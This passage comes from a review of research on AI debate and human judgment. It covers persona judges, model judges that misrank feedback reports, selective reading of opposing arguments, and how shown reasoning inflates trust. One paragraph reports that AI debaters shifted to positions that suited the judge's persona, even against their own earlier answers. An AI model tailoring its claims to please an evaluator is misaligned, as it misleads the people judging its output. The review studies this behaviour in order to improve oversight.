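Rahman and colleagues had better results with personas. GPT-4o judges given the background and COVID-19 beliefs of human participants reached 78.5% accuracy after debates, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona and 70.1% for the people themselves. A persona might prompt a model to consider the claim more carefully, but the two studies together show that personas don't always help.

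Readers want more than accuracy from a report, and models may also misjudge how useful it is. In *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?*, Havranek and Irsova (2026) asked the researchers behind 44 meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies, to rank three AI reports on their own papers. One report came from a single model in a single pass, and two came from debate tools that Havranek and Irsova had built and expected to win. The researchers preferred the single-pass report without knowing which report was which.

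If a Gemini model had ranked the reports instead of the authors, it would have put one of the debate tools first. In a separate exercise, authors who remembered the human referee's report from their journal usually ranked it first, while three AI judges almost always ranked it last. A designer relying on model judges would have reached the opposite conclusion about whether debate helped. But the authors were rating how useful the reports were for finished papers, so they may have undervalued criticism they didn't want to hear.

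### What readers do with the other side

Participants in the accuracy studies had to engage with both debaters, whereas readers at home can skip the side they dislike. In *Argumentative Experience*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) tracked the eye movements of 39 university students as they explored issues such as universal basic income and abortion. The students explored half of the issues through a debate among GPT-4 personas that they could choose and edit, and the other half through a search page with arguments for and against in two columns.

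After adjustment for the number of personas on each side, students spent 52% of their reading time on opposing arguments when they used the debate and 54% when they used the search page. Neither this difference nor the difference in how much they changed their opinions was significant, so the debate had no clear advantage over the much simpler search page.

Letting students choose the personas probably made the debate less effective. On average, they picked nearly one more persona who agreed with them than who disagreed. Students who picked more opponents tended to change their opinions more, though they may have been more open-minded to begin with. The analysis left out sessions in which a student saw only one side, so it understates how easily readers can avoid an opposing view.

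The paper reports one benefit, a "buffering effect". Students who scored higher on a questionnaire measuring confirmation bias looked less at opposing arguments, and this pattern seemed weaker in the debate. But the evidence was weak on both measures of attention (p = 0.085 and p = 0.150), so the effect may not be real. A designer can avoid the selection problem more directly by fixing the personas and showing both sides to everyone.

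Readers can also learn new arguments without changing their minds. *Supporting Perspective Acquisition and Opinion Formation on Societal Issues* (2026) describes a system that presents debates as Japanese rap battles. Viewers named 254 opinions and points for discussion before watching and another 247 afterward. Those who had known least about an issue gained the most. Learning new points is useful for someone who wants to know what a dispute is about, but the count doesn't separate good points from bad ones.

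Taking part in an argument may affect people differently from reading one. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026), 527 Americans wrote political arguments, most of them in dialogue with a chatbot. Those who defended their own view against the chatbot became less hostile to the other side, at least immediately, than those who had to argue against their own view. A friendlier conversational style helped only the second group. The experiment measured attitudes and empathy, and people can feel warmer toward opponents without judging their claims more accurately.

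### Better judgment or greater trust?

Better judgment means accepting more true claims and fewer false ones, whereas greater trust means accepting more of both. An account that only increases trust will look successful whenever the AI behind it is right, so a test of judgment has to include cases in which the AI is wrong.

Explanations often increase trust. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that people relied on an AI system's answers more when given an AI explanation than when given only the source document. They also trusted the system more, though they trusted the explanation itself no more than the document.

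Visible reasoning can even lead people to disregard what they know. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants had important information that they knew the AI lacked. They still agreed with the AI 81.7% of the time when they saw its detailed reasoning, compared with 77.3% when they saw none. A brief version of the reasoning had nearly the same effect, so the presence of reasoning seems to have mattered more than its content. A debate transcript also displays reasoning, and readers might treat its length as a sign that somebody has checked the claims.

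Readers who trust an account may check it less. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment, people who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow its advice and less likely to use the underlying evidence. The correlations were moderate to weak (0.43 and −0.29), and they don't show that trust caused either behavior. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Watching opponents argue could encourage checking by showing readers that each side's claims are open to challenge, but an agreed conclusion may discourage it.

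*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* reports that models tended to defend the position that suited the judge's persona, even when they had earlier given a different answer. Models were more persuasive when they defended their earlier answer, and whoever spoke second had an advantage. A panel can keep models from choosing positions to suit the reader by assigning positions and withholding information about the reader. It can reduce the advantage of speaking second by having both sides write at the same time.

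People who correctly change their minds about one claim may not become better at judging the next. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that conversations with an AI system reduced people's belief in false claims but did not give them a lasting ability to recognize new ones. People might learn more from a debate that shows how an opponent found an error than from an adviser that supplies the answer, but the studies by Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues did not test whether people could later find such errors by themselves.
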